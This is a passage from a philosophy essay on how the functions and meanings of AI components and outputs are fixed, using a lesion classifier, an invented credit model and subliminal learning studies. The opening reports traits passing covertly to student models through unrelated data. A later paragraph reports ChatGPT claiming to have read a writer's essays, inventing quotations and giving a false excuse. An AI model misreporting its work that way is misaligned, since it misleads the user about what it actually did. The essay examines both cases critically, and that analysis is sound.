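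The training data is also only part of the history. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. The rank of the additions limits how complex they can be. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the 8.9% for an untrained model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way. The title may overstate the result, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method the company does not disclose. Even so, someone could know every number in the training data and still be wrong about why one student loves wolves and another doesn't.

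Someone who knows that the teacher loved owls and that the student began as a copy of the same model can explain the student's answers well, but neither fact is in the lists. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) therefore suggests tracking where data comes from. In its experiments, a love of dolphins passed to the student through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, raising the student's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points.

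Subliminal learning gives some support to the out-of-reach version of the Epistemic Argument, because someone who has all of a model's data can still be unable to see a decisive part of its history. But it doesn't show that the cause is unknowable. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites later work that identifies the tainted part of an otherwise harmless data set. The finished model also sometimes reveals more than the data. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an automatic check that examined only the student model detected preferences for particular words almost perfectly, but missed another kind of trait completely.

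### What a ring in a fly's brain is evidence for

Incomplete knowledge of a history can still narrow down a part's possible functions. In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Elber-Dorozko goes further and argues that neuroscientists need history-based functions to interpret their evidence at all.

Scientists who find neurons that respond to faces often conclude that responding to faces is their function. Elber-Dorozko treats this as an inference to the best explanation, in which the function is supposed to explain the activity. A present causal role can't explain the activity. Saying that neurons respond to the angle of a line because they help to recognise objects is like saying that mercury expands because people use it in thermometers. The neurons can help only because they already respond in that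 way. But if their function is whatever past selection favoured them for, it can explain why they respond as they do.

The paper's example is the sense of direction. In one model, the brain has a closed ring of stable states, one for each direction the animal can face. The fruit fly has a physical ring of neurons in its brain, and a single patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. In mice, the corresponding neurons are scattered among others, and a ring appears only when researchers analyse the activity of many neurons mathematically. Elber-Dorozko observes that the evidence for the model is far more convincing in the fly, although the neurons could play the same causal role in both animals. The best explanation of this difference is that a structure as orderly as the fly's would probably not exist unless evolution had shaped it to represent direction.

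A defender of causal roles can reasonably answer that the layout of the fly's ring is also evidence about how its neurons connect and act on one another now, and therefore about their present role. Elber-Dorozko's argument is stronger on why the ring is there than on whether it represents direction.

The same reasoning can help someone who has a network but no record of its training. Suppose U's incoming weights pick out a straight edge with evenly spaced marks. Random weights would almost never form such a pattern, so training very probably shaped U to respond to something like a ruler. Researchers would have to check that untrained networks do not contain similar units, since interpretability methods have given misleading results on random networks before. They still could not tell from this inference whether U's function is to detect rulers or to indicate malignancy.

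Knowing a system's history can also help researchers avoid mistaking a side effect for a function. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The model may predict the heat quite well, but it misses that the heat is a side effect of making light. Elber-Dorozko thinks neuroscientists risk this mistake when they train a network on a task and infer from its resemblance to brain activity that the brain works the same way. In a 2014 study, a network trained to classify objects predicted 48.5% of the variation in neurons' activity in a monkey's visual system. That network may be a good guide to how monkeys see, but a network trained to play chess would be a poor guide to how people play it, because evolution did not shape brains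 for chess.

History is one more piece of evidence about how a system works now. Elber-Dorozko does not claim that systems with different histories must work differently. History is useful in the case of the owl-loving student, whose training rewarded it only for predicting numbers. On a history-based theory, its love of owls is a side effect, like the bulb's heat, so the history gives a researcher no reason to expect a component whose function is to praise owls. She could know the function of every weight that training changed and still not know why the student likes owls, until she also knew what else those changes did.

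### Using history to debunk

Some people use a model's history to argue that it lacks mental states. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues divide such arguments into two types. The first is an argument that the history makes mental states unnecessary as an explanation, such as Babic and Wilson's explanation that chatbots say they are conscious because they mimic human dialogue. The second is an argument that the history rules out mental states. For example, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a model cannot mean anything by its words because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

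Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an argument of the first type works only if the two explanations compete and the historical one is better. Often they don't compete. "The model learned to predict the next word" is compatible with "the model reasons", because predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may take some reasoning. The historical explanation can also be too general to be much use, since it applies equally to a model with a general grasp of other people's beliefs and to one that relies on superficial patterns. They accept that debunking is more plausible for reports of conscious experience, because the training text contains so many examples to copy.

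Their objection to the second type is that nobody has shown that meaning requires such a history. They add that a model may learn during training to represent what people think, especially when the training rewards answers that people prefer.

These replies are convincing against arguments that mention only the general method of training, but they don't rule out better arguments that use the details. For example, suppose engineers removed all talk of experience from the training text. Copying would no longer be a good explanation if the model still reported experiences, but it would look more likely if the reports stopped.

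The details matter in the same way for U. Knowing where the labels came from helps us decide whether U is for detecting malignancy or a clinician's concern. Knowing only that training reduced the classifier's loss doesn't help, because that is true on every account of what U is for.

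## Whether the purposes of designers and users can fix a component's function

A hospital can use the lesion classifier for years without learning how it was trained. Its staff still know that they use it to find cancers. If that purpose could give U a function, premise 2 would be false for a reason unrelated to training.

Hurshman's argument implies that the purposes of designers and users can't fix a component's function. He holds that people's intentions give a part a function only if those people have beliefs about the part, and by premise 3, engineers had no beliefs about parts like U. Whether he is right depends on how purposes give functions to the parts of ordinary machines.

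### Plans for using things

Adults think of an artefact as something a designer made on purpose to fulfil some function, according to Kelemen and Carey (2007). A more exact theory comes from Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*. They start with the use plan, a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. Making coffee, for example, includes pouring water into the pot and filling the filter. On their theory, a person justifiably ascribes a function to a thing, relative to a use plan, if and only if

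- she believes that the thing has a certain capacity, and that the plan works partly because of it,
- she can justify these beliefs, and
- she has passed on the plan and these beliefs to other people, or someone has passed on the plan to her and told her that its designer holds them.

They call it the ICE theory, because it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories.

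The demand for justification rules out wild intentions. As de Ridder (2006) points out in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, a mad designer who builds something from matchsticks and intends it to be a spacecraft has not made a spacecraft. The third condition explains how people know what things are for without taking them apart. De Ridder compares two expectations about a car, that it will start when the driver turns the key and that its hum will send a child to sleep. The driver may have plenty of experience to support both, but competent designers support only the first, and she could rely on their word before she had ever driven the car.

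Nobody can give her such assurance about U. An earlier version of the theory, which de Ridder quotes, requires that the plan's developers selected the thing for its capacity. Nobody selected U for anything, so Hurshman's conclusion follows on that version. The 2009 wording is more lenient. A researcher who discovers U, shows that it helps the classifier to find cancers and explains this to the hospital seems to meet all three conditions. She can then justifiably ascribe a function to U, although nobody could have done so before. Most components of a large model would still be undiscovered.

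According to *Engineering, science and biology*, the theory also allows people to ascribe "functional roles" from a physical analysis, without any use plan. U certainly has such roles, but like Cummins's causal roles, they set no standard that U could fail to meet.

The ICE theory is about when people may ascribe a function to a thing, which is not quite the same as when the thing has one. Someone could accept that no engineer was ever entitled to ascribe a function to U and still think that U has one.

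### Roman concrete

The philosopher Iwan Williams defends a view of this kind in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, which was on the programme of ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He is also the first author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. His account has two steps:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
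- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word. Its components get their functions from what they contribute to those answers, so a component can have a function even if nobody has any beliefs about it.

Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have imagined these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams argues that the minerals had the function of forming the plates because that is how they served this purpose. If he is right, Hurshman's step fails, because premise 3 can be true while people's purposes still give functions to parts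 they know nothing about.

However, the Romans presumably kept using the recipe because earlier structures had lasted. The minerals may therefore have a history-based function as well, so the example doesn't show that purposes matter more than history. A better test is a builder who hits on the right mixture by luck and uses it for a single sea wall. On Williams's account, the minerals have their function as soon as the wall is in use, whereas on a history-based account they have none until their success has helped something persist. It seems natural to say that the minerals already have a function in this wall, which favours Williams.

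Like Cummins's, his definition may be too generous. The dirt that happens to act as a one-way valve seems to acquire a function if people use the pipe to carry water in one direction. Under the ICE theory, nobody has grounds to ascribe a function to the dirt until, say, a plumber notices what it does and decides to leave it there.

### What a theory of function should do

Williams sets three requirements for a function to help determine what a model's internal states represent. The first is normativity, meaning that a component can fail to do what it is supposed to do. People deploy the lesion classifier to find cancers, so a component malfunctions if it does not make its characteristic contribution to finding them.

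The word "characteristic" matters here. Read literally, the definition gives a function only to a component that actually contributes, so a damaged copy of U stuck at 0 would have none. De Ridder deals with a similar problem in the ICE theory. If someone removes the microphone from a phone and the owner finds out, she no longer believes that the phone can transmit her voice, so under the theory it seems she can't say that transmitting it is the phone's function. De Ridder's solution is to replace that belief with the belief that the phone would have had the capacity if nobody had interfered. Williams could similarly say that the damaged copy should do what U does in intact copies of the classifier.

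The second requirement is that a state can misrepresent something. A component misrepresents something if its deployment function is to carry information about that thing and it fails to do so. History-based functions also meet the first two requirements, but Williams thinks they fail the third, explanatory relevance. Researchers say what a component represents to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. He argues that these aims largely don't concern a model's history. Researchers want to explain how well a model performs the tasks people use it for now, which may differ from what training rewarded.

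Williams's earlier paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. A language model that has only learned to predict text still names Warsaw as the capital. That answer is correct if the model's task is to give the most likely next word, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. In that paper, Williams used the model's training history to determine its task, so the answer counted as a success. On his newer account, the answer is a failure if a quiz company uses the model to answer factual questions.

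The choice also affects how researchers should score their experiments. The earlier paper discusses a 2023 study by Chen, Gan and colleagues, who found patterns in two language models that matched the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's true position, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams objected that both models had only learned to predict text, so the right measure was how probable their answers were rather than how accurate. On the deployment account, accuracy is the right measure for anyone who uses the models to answer geography questions.

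Williams's charge is a good objection to the view that training sets the standard for a model that people now use for something else. It is a weaker objection to the idea that history matters to researchers, because building better models is one of the aims he lists, and a manufacturer needs the training history for that. The standards set by training and by current use also often agree. The fine-tuning that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe rewards accurate answers, which are usually what people want from the chatbot.

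### One unit, four purposes

The same classifier, with the same weights, could serve very different people:

| Who uses the classifier, and for what | What U contributes | U's deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that measures worrying lesions wants to tell cancers from harmless moles | It raises the scores of cancers more often than those of moles | To detect rulers, and so to indicate malignancy |
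| A clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph wants the same | It adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't help to tell them apart | None |
| An archivist wants to find photographs with rulers in them | It raises the scores of those photographs | To detect rulers |
| A dishonest surgeon wants to sell needless operations | It pushes harmless moles over the threshold | To cause false alarms |

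In the first row, U contributes to the clinic's purpose by indicating malignancy, which it does by detecting rulers. Williams's definition therefore seems to give U both functions, as the training history did. The old dispute about U's content remains unsettled, because the definition doesn't determine whether U's activation represents a ruler or malignancy.

The clinic's purpose may also be less definite than it appears in the table. Its clinicians already know which lesions worry them, so they may want a second opinion based only on how a lesion looks. In that case, U works against their purpose and has no function. If the staff have never considered the matter, their intentions may not determine whether U has a function. They can still decide what they want, whereas nobody can go back and give the engineers beliefs about U.

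The surgeon's scheme is plausible, since scale bars alone caused the commercial network that Winkler and colleagues tested to make mistakes. On Williams's account, when the surgeon uses the classifier, U's function is to produce a false alarm. A component can have a function that serves a harmful purpose, as each part of a bomb does.

Houkes and Vermaas accept that an object can be different things under different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes a high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner when they take a low dose daily to prevent clots. They limit this relativity by distinguishing proper use, which follows a plan that society has made standard, from alternative use. A screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, even though people sometimes open cans with one. By that standard, the clinic's use of the classifier is proper and the surgeon's is alternative. Williams's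 definition treats design, deployment and use alike, so he must either adopt a similar ranking or admit that a component malfunctions only relative to somebody's purpose.

A ranking would help less with a general-purpose chatbot. Houkes and Vermaas remark that devices with more and more uses, such as mobile phones, either play a part in many definite plans or have no clear part in any. Suppose a component of a chatbot makes invented details more convincing. It helps a novelist but harms a student who is checking facts, though both are using the chatbot in ways its makers encourage.

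### A changing function and an unchanged output

Suppose the first clinic and the surgeon both run the classifier on the photograph of the benign lesion with a ruler beside it. The classifier computes the same score by the same steps in both cases, but U's function differs, so the function can't explain the score. A history-based function at least indicates why the classifier came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The surgeon's purpose can't indicate this, because he formed it after training ended.

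De Ridder distinguishes explaining why a thing has a certain function from explaining how its structure enables it to perform that function, since the two are easy to confuse. He discusses Newcomen's steam engine, which people built to drive water pumps. Its boiler, cylinder and piston explain how it can drive a pump, but they don't show that this is its function, since someone could also use the engine to tear things apart. To learn its function, one has to consider something outside the engine, such as its designers or users, although their intentions are not part of the explanation of how steam moves the piston.

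Williams can reply that researchers often want to know why a model succeeded or failed, not why it produced a particular score. The clinic wants to know why the classifier raised a false alarm, and the surgeon wants to know why his trick worked. Their purposes determine which outputs count as failures and which contributions are worth studying. This is a real kind of explanatory relevance, and it matters to anyone deciding what to repair. But the causal facts are enough to answer both questions. Someone who knew them would know why the classifier labelled the lesion "malignant", even without knowing who was using it or for what.

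### Functions that people can find out

On Williams's account, the minerals in Roman concrete had their function for many centuries before anyone could know about it. His account therefore implies that functions can exist without anyone being aware of them. That is enough to defeat the no-function version of the Epistemic Argument, but a sceptic who thinks that functions exist and cannot be known could accept his account.

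The sceptic would then have to explain why researchers can't discover purpose-based functions, which is harder than explaining why they can't discover history-based ones. To learn U's deployment function, a researcher needs to know what the hospital uses the classifier for and how U contributes to that. She can ask the staff about the purpose, then measure U's contribution by running the hospital's own photographs with U held at 0 and counting how many more cancers the classifier misses and how many false alarms it avoids. She doesn't need a record of the training. Purposes also rule out many contrived rival interpretations. For example, the eight-bit processor's overflow is an error if its user wants sums, even if its circuits might also fit another rule.

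Contributions are harder to identify in language models. A component might help a model name capitals by tracking which city really is each country's capital, or by tracking which names often occur together in text. In an earlier paper, Williams proposes adjusting the model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then separately adjusting them to match the common word pairs, to see which change improves the model's performance more. Researchers would need countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned with them, such as Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Chen, Gan and colleagues carried out only the geographical half of such a comparison. The other half looks difficult but not impossible, so present ignorance about these components is no reason to think that their functions are unknowable.

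Premise 4 is still true as stated, because no one can tell from a network's structure and behaviour alone what people want from it. But if researchers can also use people's purposes as evidence, they can often establish a component's deployment function by experiment, at least when those purposes are definite. The same experiments also explain the output. By the time the researcher can say what U is for in the hospital, she has already learned why the classifier called the benign lesion malignant, by holding U at 0.

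## Explaining an output by what it is about

People can explain their actions without knowing how their brains produce them. A loan officer, for example, can say that she turned down an applicant because he had missed six payments. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that explaining an AI system doesn't require knowledge of its internal structure either. People need to know what its outputs are about, and facts outside the system determine that. Such an explanation avoids premise 1 because it doesn't cite any component's function.

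### Lucie's credit rating

The main example in *Making AI Intelligible* is SmartCredit, an invented neural network. Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives the bank her financial history. SmartCredit classifies her as "high risk", and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what this output means and what makes it mean that. Presumably she also wants to know why SmartCredit classified her that way.

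It is easy to explain why many machines' outputs mean what they do. The departures board at a railway station is about trains because people designed its program to put information about trains into words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept this explanation for systems like the board but not for chatbots, because no engineer decides what a chatbot's sentences should convey. SmartCredit falls in between. Its engineers chose the words "high risk", but not the combinations of income and spending that produce them. If training had gone so badly that the network picked out people who bank online, it would be doubtful that the label alone could make its outputs about risk.

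### From baptism to training

Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's causal account of names. Someone first gives a person or thing a name, for example by pointing at a baby and saying what he is called. Other people then pass the name along in a chain, each intending to refer to whatever the previous speaker referred to. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

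The chain allows people to refer to someone they are badly mistaken about. Suppose a student first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, which credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, although Kurt Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss this example, which they adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

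SmartCredit doesn't fit Kripke's account as it stands. Nobody baptized its outputs, and SmartCredit doesn't intend to use "high risk" as people do. Cappelen and Dever reply that philosophers developed such theories by thinking about human beings, and that some of the conditions may be specific to humans. They therefore loosen the notion of anchoring. A baptism connects a word with a thing through causal contact, and training can do the same. Records of past borrowers affected SmartCredit's weights, so the borrowers' real circumstances helped determine when the trained system outputs "high risk". On the looser notion, this history can make the output about being a high risk.

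Cappelen and Dever treat names slightly differently, borrowing the idea of a mental file, a collection of information somebody associates with a name. The file is about the dominant source of that information. Suppose 37 of the 40 entries in Lucie's file come from her own accounts, and three come from another customer with the same name. The file is still about Lucie, but it contains three errors. The principle, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, covers information a system receives during training. Lucie's details reach SmartCredit only when she applies, so Cappelen and Dever also need the principle to cover information that arrives later.

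An externalist also has to choose how much of the training helps determine what an output means. Engineers might train one version of SmartCredit with the Brier score and another with log loss. If a borrower defaulted and the system had given default a probability of p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² and the log loss is −ln p. Lowering p from 10% to 1% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log loss, from 2.3 to 4.6. Both losses are lowest on average when the system gives the true probability, but a system too simple to find the true probability for every borrower may classify some borrowers differently depending on which loss the engineers used.

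"High risk" might then have slightly different meanings in the two versions, or it might have the same meaning in both and the versions might make different mistakes. The second description seems better. If every detail of training affected the meaning, a system could hardly ever be wrong, because each apparent mistake would be correct under the meaning its training had produced.

### The interpretation that teaches people most

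Training usually connects an output with several things. It might connect SmartCredit's output "high risk" with both the risk of default and living in certain districts. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the interpretation that maximises the interpreter's knowledge, a principle that doesn't require SmartCredit to know anything.

Suppose SmartCredit outputs "high risk" for 100 applicants. All 100 live in five poor districts, and 95 of them really are high risks. If the output means "lives in one of these districts", it is true every time, but the bank learns nothing because the addresses are on the application forms. The bank can learn a great deal if the output means "is a high risk", which is false for five applicants. The principle therefore favours the second interpretation, even though the system is less accurate under it.

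Different people may learn most from different interpretations, which is a difficulty for the principle. A regulator investigating discrimination who has the outputs but not the addresses might learn more by treating the output as a sign of where people live. It would be strange if the output changed its meaning when the bank forwarded it to her. She can use it as evidence about addresses without taking it to be about them, just as a doctor can learn from a patient's slurred speech something that the patient's words don't mean. The principle is more plausible as a way to choose among meanings that the training history already supports, with the system's ordinary users as the interpreters.

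### What the output means and why it appeared

Suppose two versions of SmartCredit learned from the same records with the same loss but started from different random weights. One came to rely mainly on missed payments and the other on districts. Both classify Lucie as "high risk". On Cappelen and Dever's account, the two outputs have the same meaning because training connected both with the same property. But the first version produced its output because Lucie missed payments, and the second because of where she lives. Lucie could know exactly what the output means without knowing which explanation is true.

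Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that their account reveals nothing about the internal reasoning behind an output. It does explain why the output counts as classifying Lucie as high risk. But the Epistemic Argument concerns why the system gave her that output, which may have a quite different explanation.

The comparison with people doesn't solve this problem. The loan officer's explanation is informative because it gives her reason for refusing, not because it identifies what her refusal was about. The counterpart in an AI system would be a belief or some other state that led to the output, as in Zerilli's approach. A theory of content could help to identify such a state, but one would still have to show that the system was in that state and that the state affected the output.

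Some systems can give reasons for their outputs, but understanding those reasons isn't enough to explain the outputs, because the reasons may be false. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it said that it could usually read posts on one website but had been unable to retrieve an essay from another. In fact, it hadn't read the essays on either. Stone and Stojnić attribute the flattery in such answers to training that rewards what human raters prefer, and the invented details to a process that selects likely text without checking it against evidence.

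Knowing what an output is about helps to show that it is wrong. If the lesion classifier's output "malignant" is about cancer, it is false of the benign lesion. But this doesn't explain how the classifier made the mistake, because it leaves out the ruler.

Content may also help to explain what people do with an output. The bank's staff refused Lucie's mortgage because they took "high risk" to mean that she was unlikely to repay it. They would have acted differently if "high risk" had been the name of a savings account. Here the meaning helps to explain why the bank refused the mortgage, which is a separate question from why SmartCredit produced its output.

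### Reading thoughts from computations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) also proposes looking for content inside the system. He wants researchers to identify its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of the most important of these states. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square has an 80% chance of achieving this, and the resulting goal of making that move.

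A list of the concepts active in a network would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. A system can also have different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers observes that it might believe that a certain group is often refused loans, or have this as a goal. The difference would matter to Lucie if SmartCredit relied on her district, though a classifier this simple may not have anything worth calling a goal. Chalmers allows for a looser notion of attitudes, on which even a thermostat has a goal, to avoid settling whether AI systems have minds.

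Chalmers gives some support to the idea that explanations should cite content. He argues that an account of a system's algorithm might predict all its actions without explaining why the system performed them. This is too strong if explaining why means giving causes, since an algorithmic account can show that the ruler raised the malignancy score through U. It is more plausible if explaining why means giving reasons. But Chalmers thinks that several kinds of explanation can be useful at once.

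He also recognises that externalism about content makes his project harder. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different substance that looks and behaves like water. A person on Earth and her double there could be alike inside, but her word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to the other substance. Their beliefs differ too, so nobody could identify those beliefs from the computations in their heads alone.

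Something similar could happen with SmartCredit. Two banks could have records that contain exactly the same numbers. At one bank, a 1 in the last column means that a customer defaulted, and at the other it means that the customer moved to a competitor. If the banks train identical networks in the same way, they will end up with identical weights. A high score is about default at the first bank and about leaving at the second. An engineer who had only the weights couldn't tell which of the two a high score was about.

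Chalmers suggests three ways to accommodate this. Researchers can include facts about the environment in what they interpret, although it isn't always clear which facts to include, and some may be unknown. They can also restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or they can combine the two, using environmental facts where they have them and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" where they don't.

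For the two banks, including the environment is easy, because somebody can ask what the last column records. The narrow content might be something like "resembles the customers with a 1 in the last column". That would explain why both networks gave an applicant the same score, since the difference in meaning had no effect on the computation. But it wouldn't establish whether the score was right, which depends on whether the applicant defaults at one bank and on whether she leaves at the other. So externalism makes it harder to say what an output is about, but the additional facts it requires don't explain how the system arrived at that output.

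### Whether an output needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs of large language models are about anything. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural.

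Such an intention needn't be a conscious decision. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and on their account it is enough that the animal concept led her to speak. They argue that a language model has no counterpart to these concepts, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind the text is about. But this describes only the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the model then calculates new numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "racket" in a text about tennis can have a different representation from "racket" in a complaint about noise. This weakens the claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes the two words spelled "bat", though it doesn't show that the model has intentions.

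Externalists have replied that a model can borrow its meanings. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a model learns from words that already have a history of meaningful use, and this may be enough for it to refer to Peano, as it was for the student. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the student can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they point out that Kripke required her to intend to use the name as her source did. They add that a general intention to speak like everyone else wouldn't determine which kind of bat a speaker means.

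Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a different objection to Cappelen and Dever's principle about dominant sources. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the name has one representation in the model, it may have no dominant source, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer. In that case the model would refer to the boxer even when it gave another Muhammad his credit score. They also observe that causes are everywhere, and that most effects don't represent their causes.

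In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever give a general answer to the demand for intentions. If human utterances get their meanings from intentions, and AI systems have no intentions, then AI outputs need a different account of their meaning. They suggest that the programmers' intentions could perhaps give the outputs their meanings. Similarly, where a theory ties human meaning to perception and action, they suggest that the meaning of AI outputs might be tied to the input and output of data.

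This answer assumes that the outputs have meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that people only pretend they do. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence about a bat, a passer-by might read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. People can also learn from this kind of pretence. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers should take the word to mean the animal, because that interpretation is the most likely to give them knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend much the same principle of interpretation as Cappelen and Dever, but they see no reason to think it reveals what an output really means.

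Cappelen and Dever can reply that the ant would have left the same trail if there had never been any bats, whereas SmartCredit's training repeatedly corrected its outputs against the records of real borrowers. This difference also helps answer the objection that most effects don't represent their causes, since most effects were never corrected in this way. Theories that derive content from selected functions rely on the same kind of history. The reply is stronger for SmartCredit than for a language model, whose training may have corrected it only against other text.

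Externalists can also explain many cases in which several people share the name Muhammad. SmartCredit receives one customer's file, and the source of that file determines whom the score is about, however many other Muhammads appear in the training data. For a chatbot, the surrounding text can often determine whom the name refers to. If nothing in the text favours one Muhammad over another, the name may have no definite reference there, but it doesn't follow that every output is meaningless.

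Hattiangadi and Schoubye use another thought experiment to challenge the suggestion that a language model preserves the meaning of its training text somewhat as a photocopier does. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on its writings would plausibly acquire the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the process isn't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But externalists can accept the story, because on their view identical outputs can differ in meaning when their histories differ, as the scores of the two banks do.

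Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that even human speakers can produce a particular word without intending to. Someone who says "tennis bat" when she means to say "tennis racket" has still produced the word "bat". On their account, which word a person produces depends on which item in her mental vocabulary guided her speech, and on the causal history that connects this item to the word's origin. They argue that a similar account covers chatbots, without assuming that chatbots have minds.

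The slip of the tongue is good evidence that intentions don't always determine which word somebody has produced, but it is less clear that causal history can replace intentions in every case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The history of the word "she" doesn't show which woman was wearing the glasses. So a chatbot's sentence may have a definite meaning in most respects even if it isn't settled what some of its pronouns refer to.

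In a later book, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that the book doesn't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be. Their own account shows that someone can attribute meanings to outputs without accepting this thesis.

Little of this affects the explanation of why the bank refused Lucie. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion extended to SmartCredit, "high risk" would have meant nothing when it appeared on the screen, but the staff would still have taken it to mean that she was unlikely to repay a loan, and refused her for that reason. They can also check her finances to find out whether she is a high risk. To learn why SmartCredit put those words beside her name, somebody would still have to find out which of her details made the difference.
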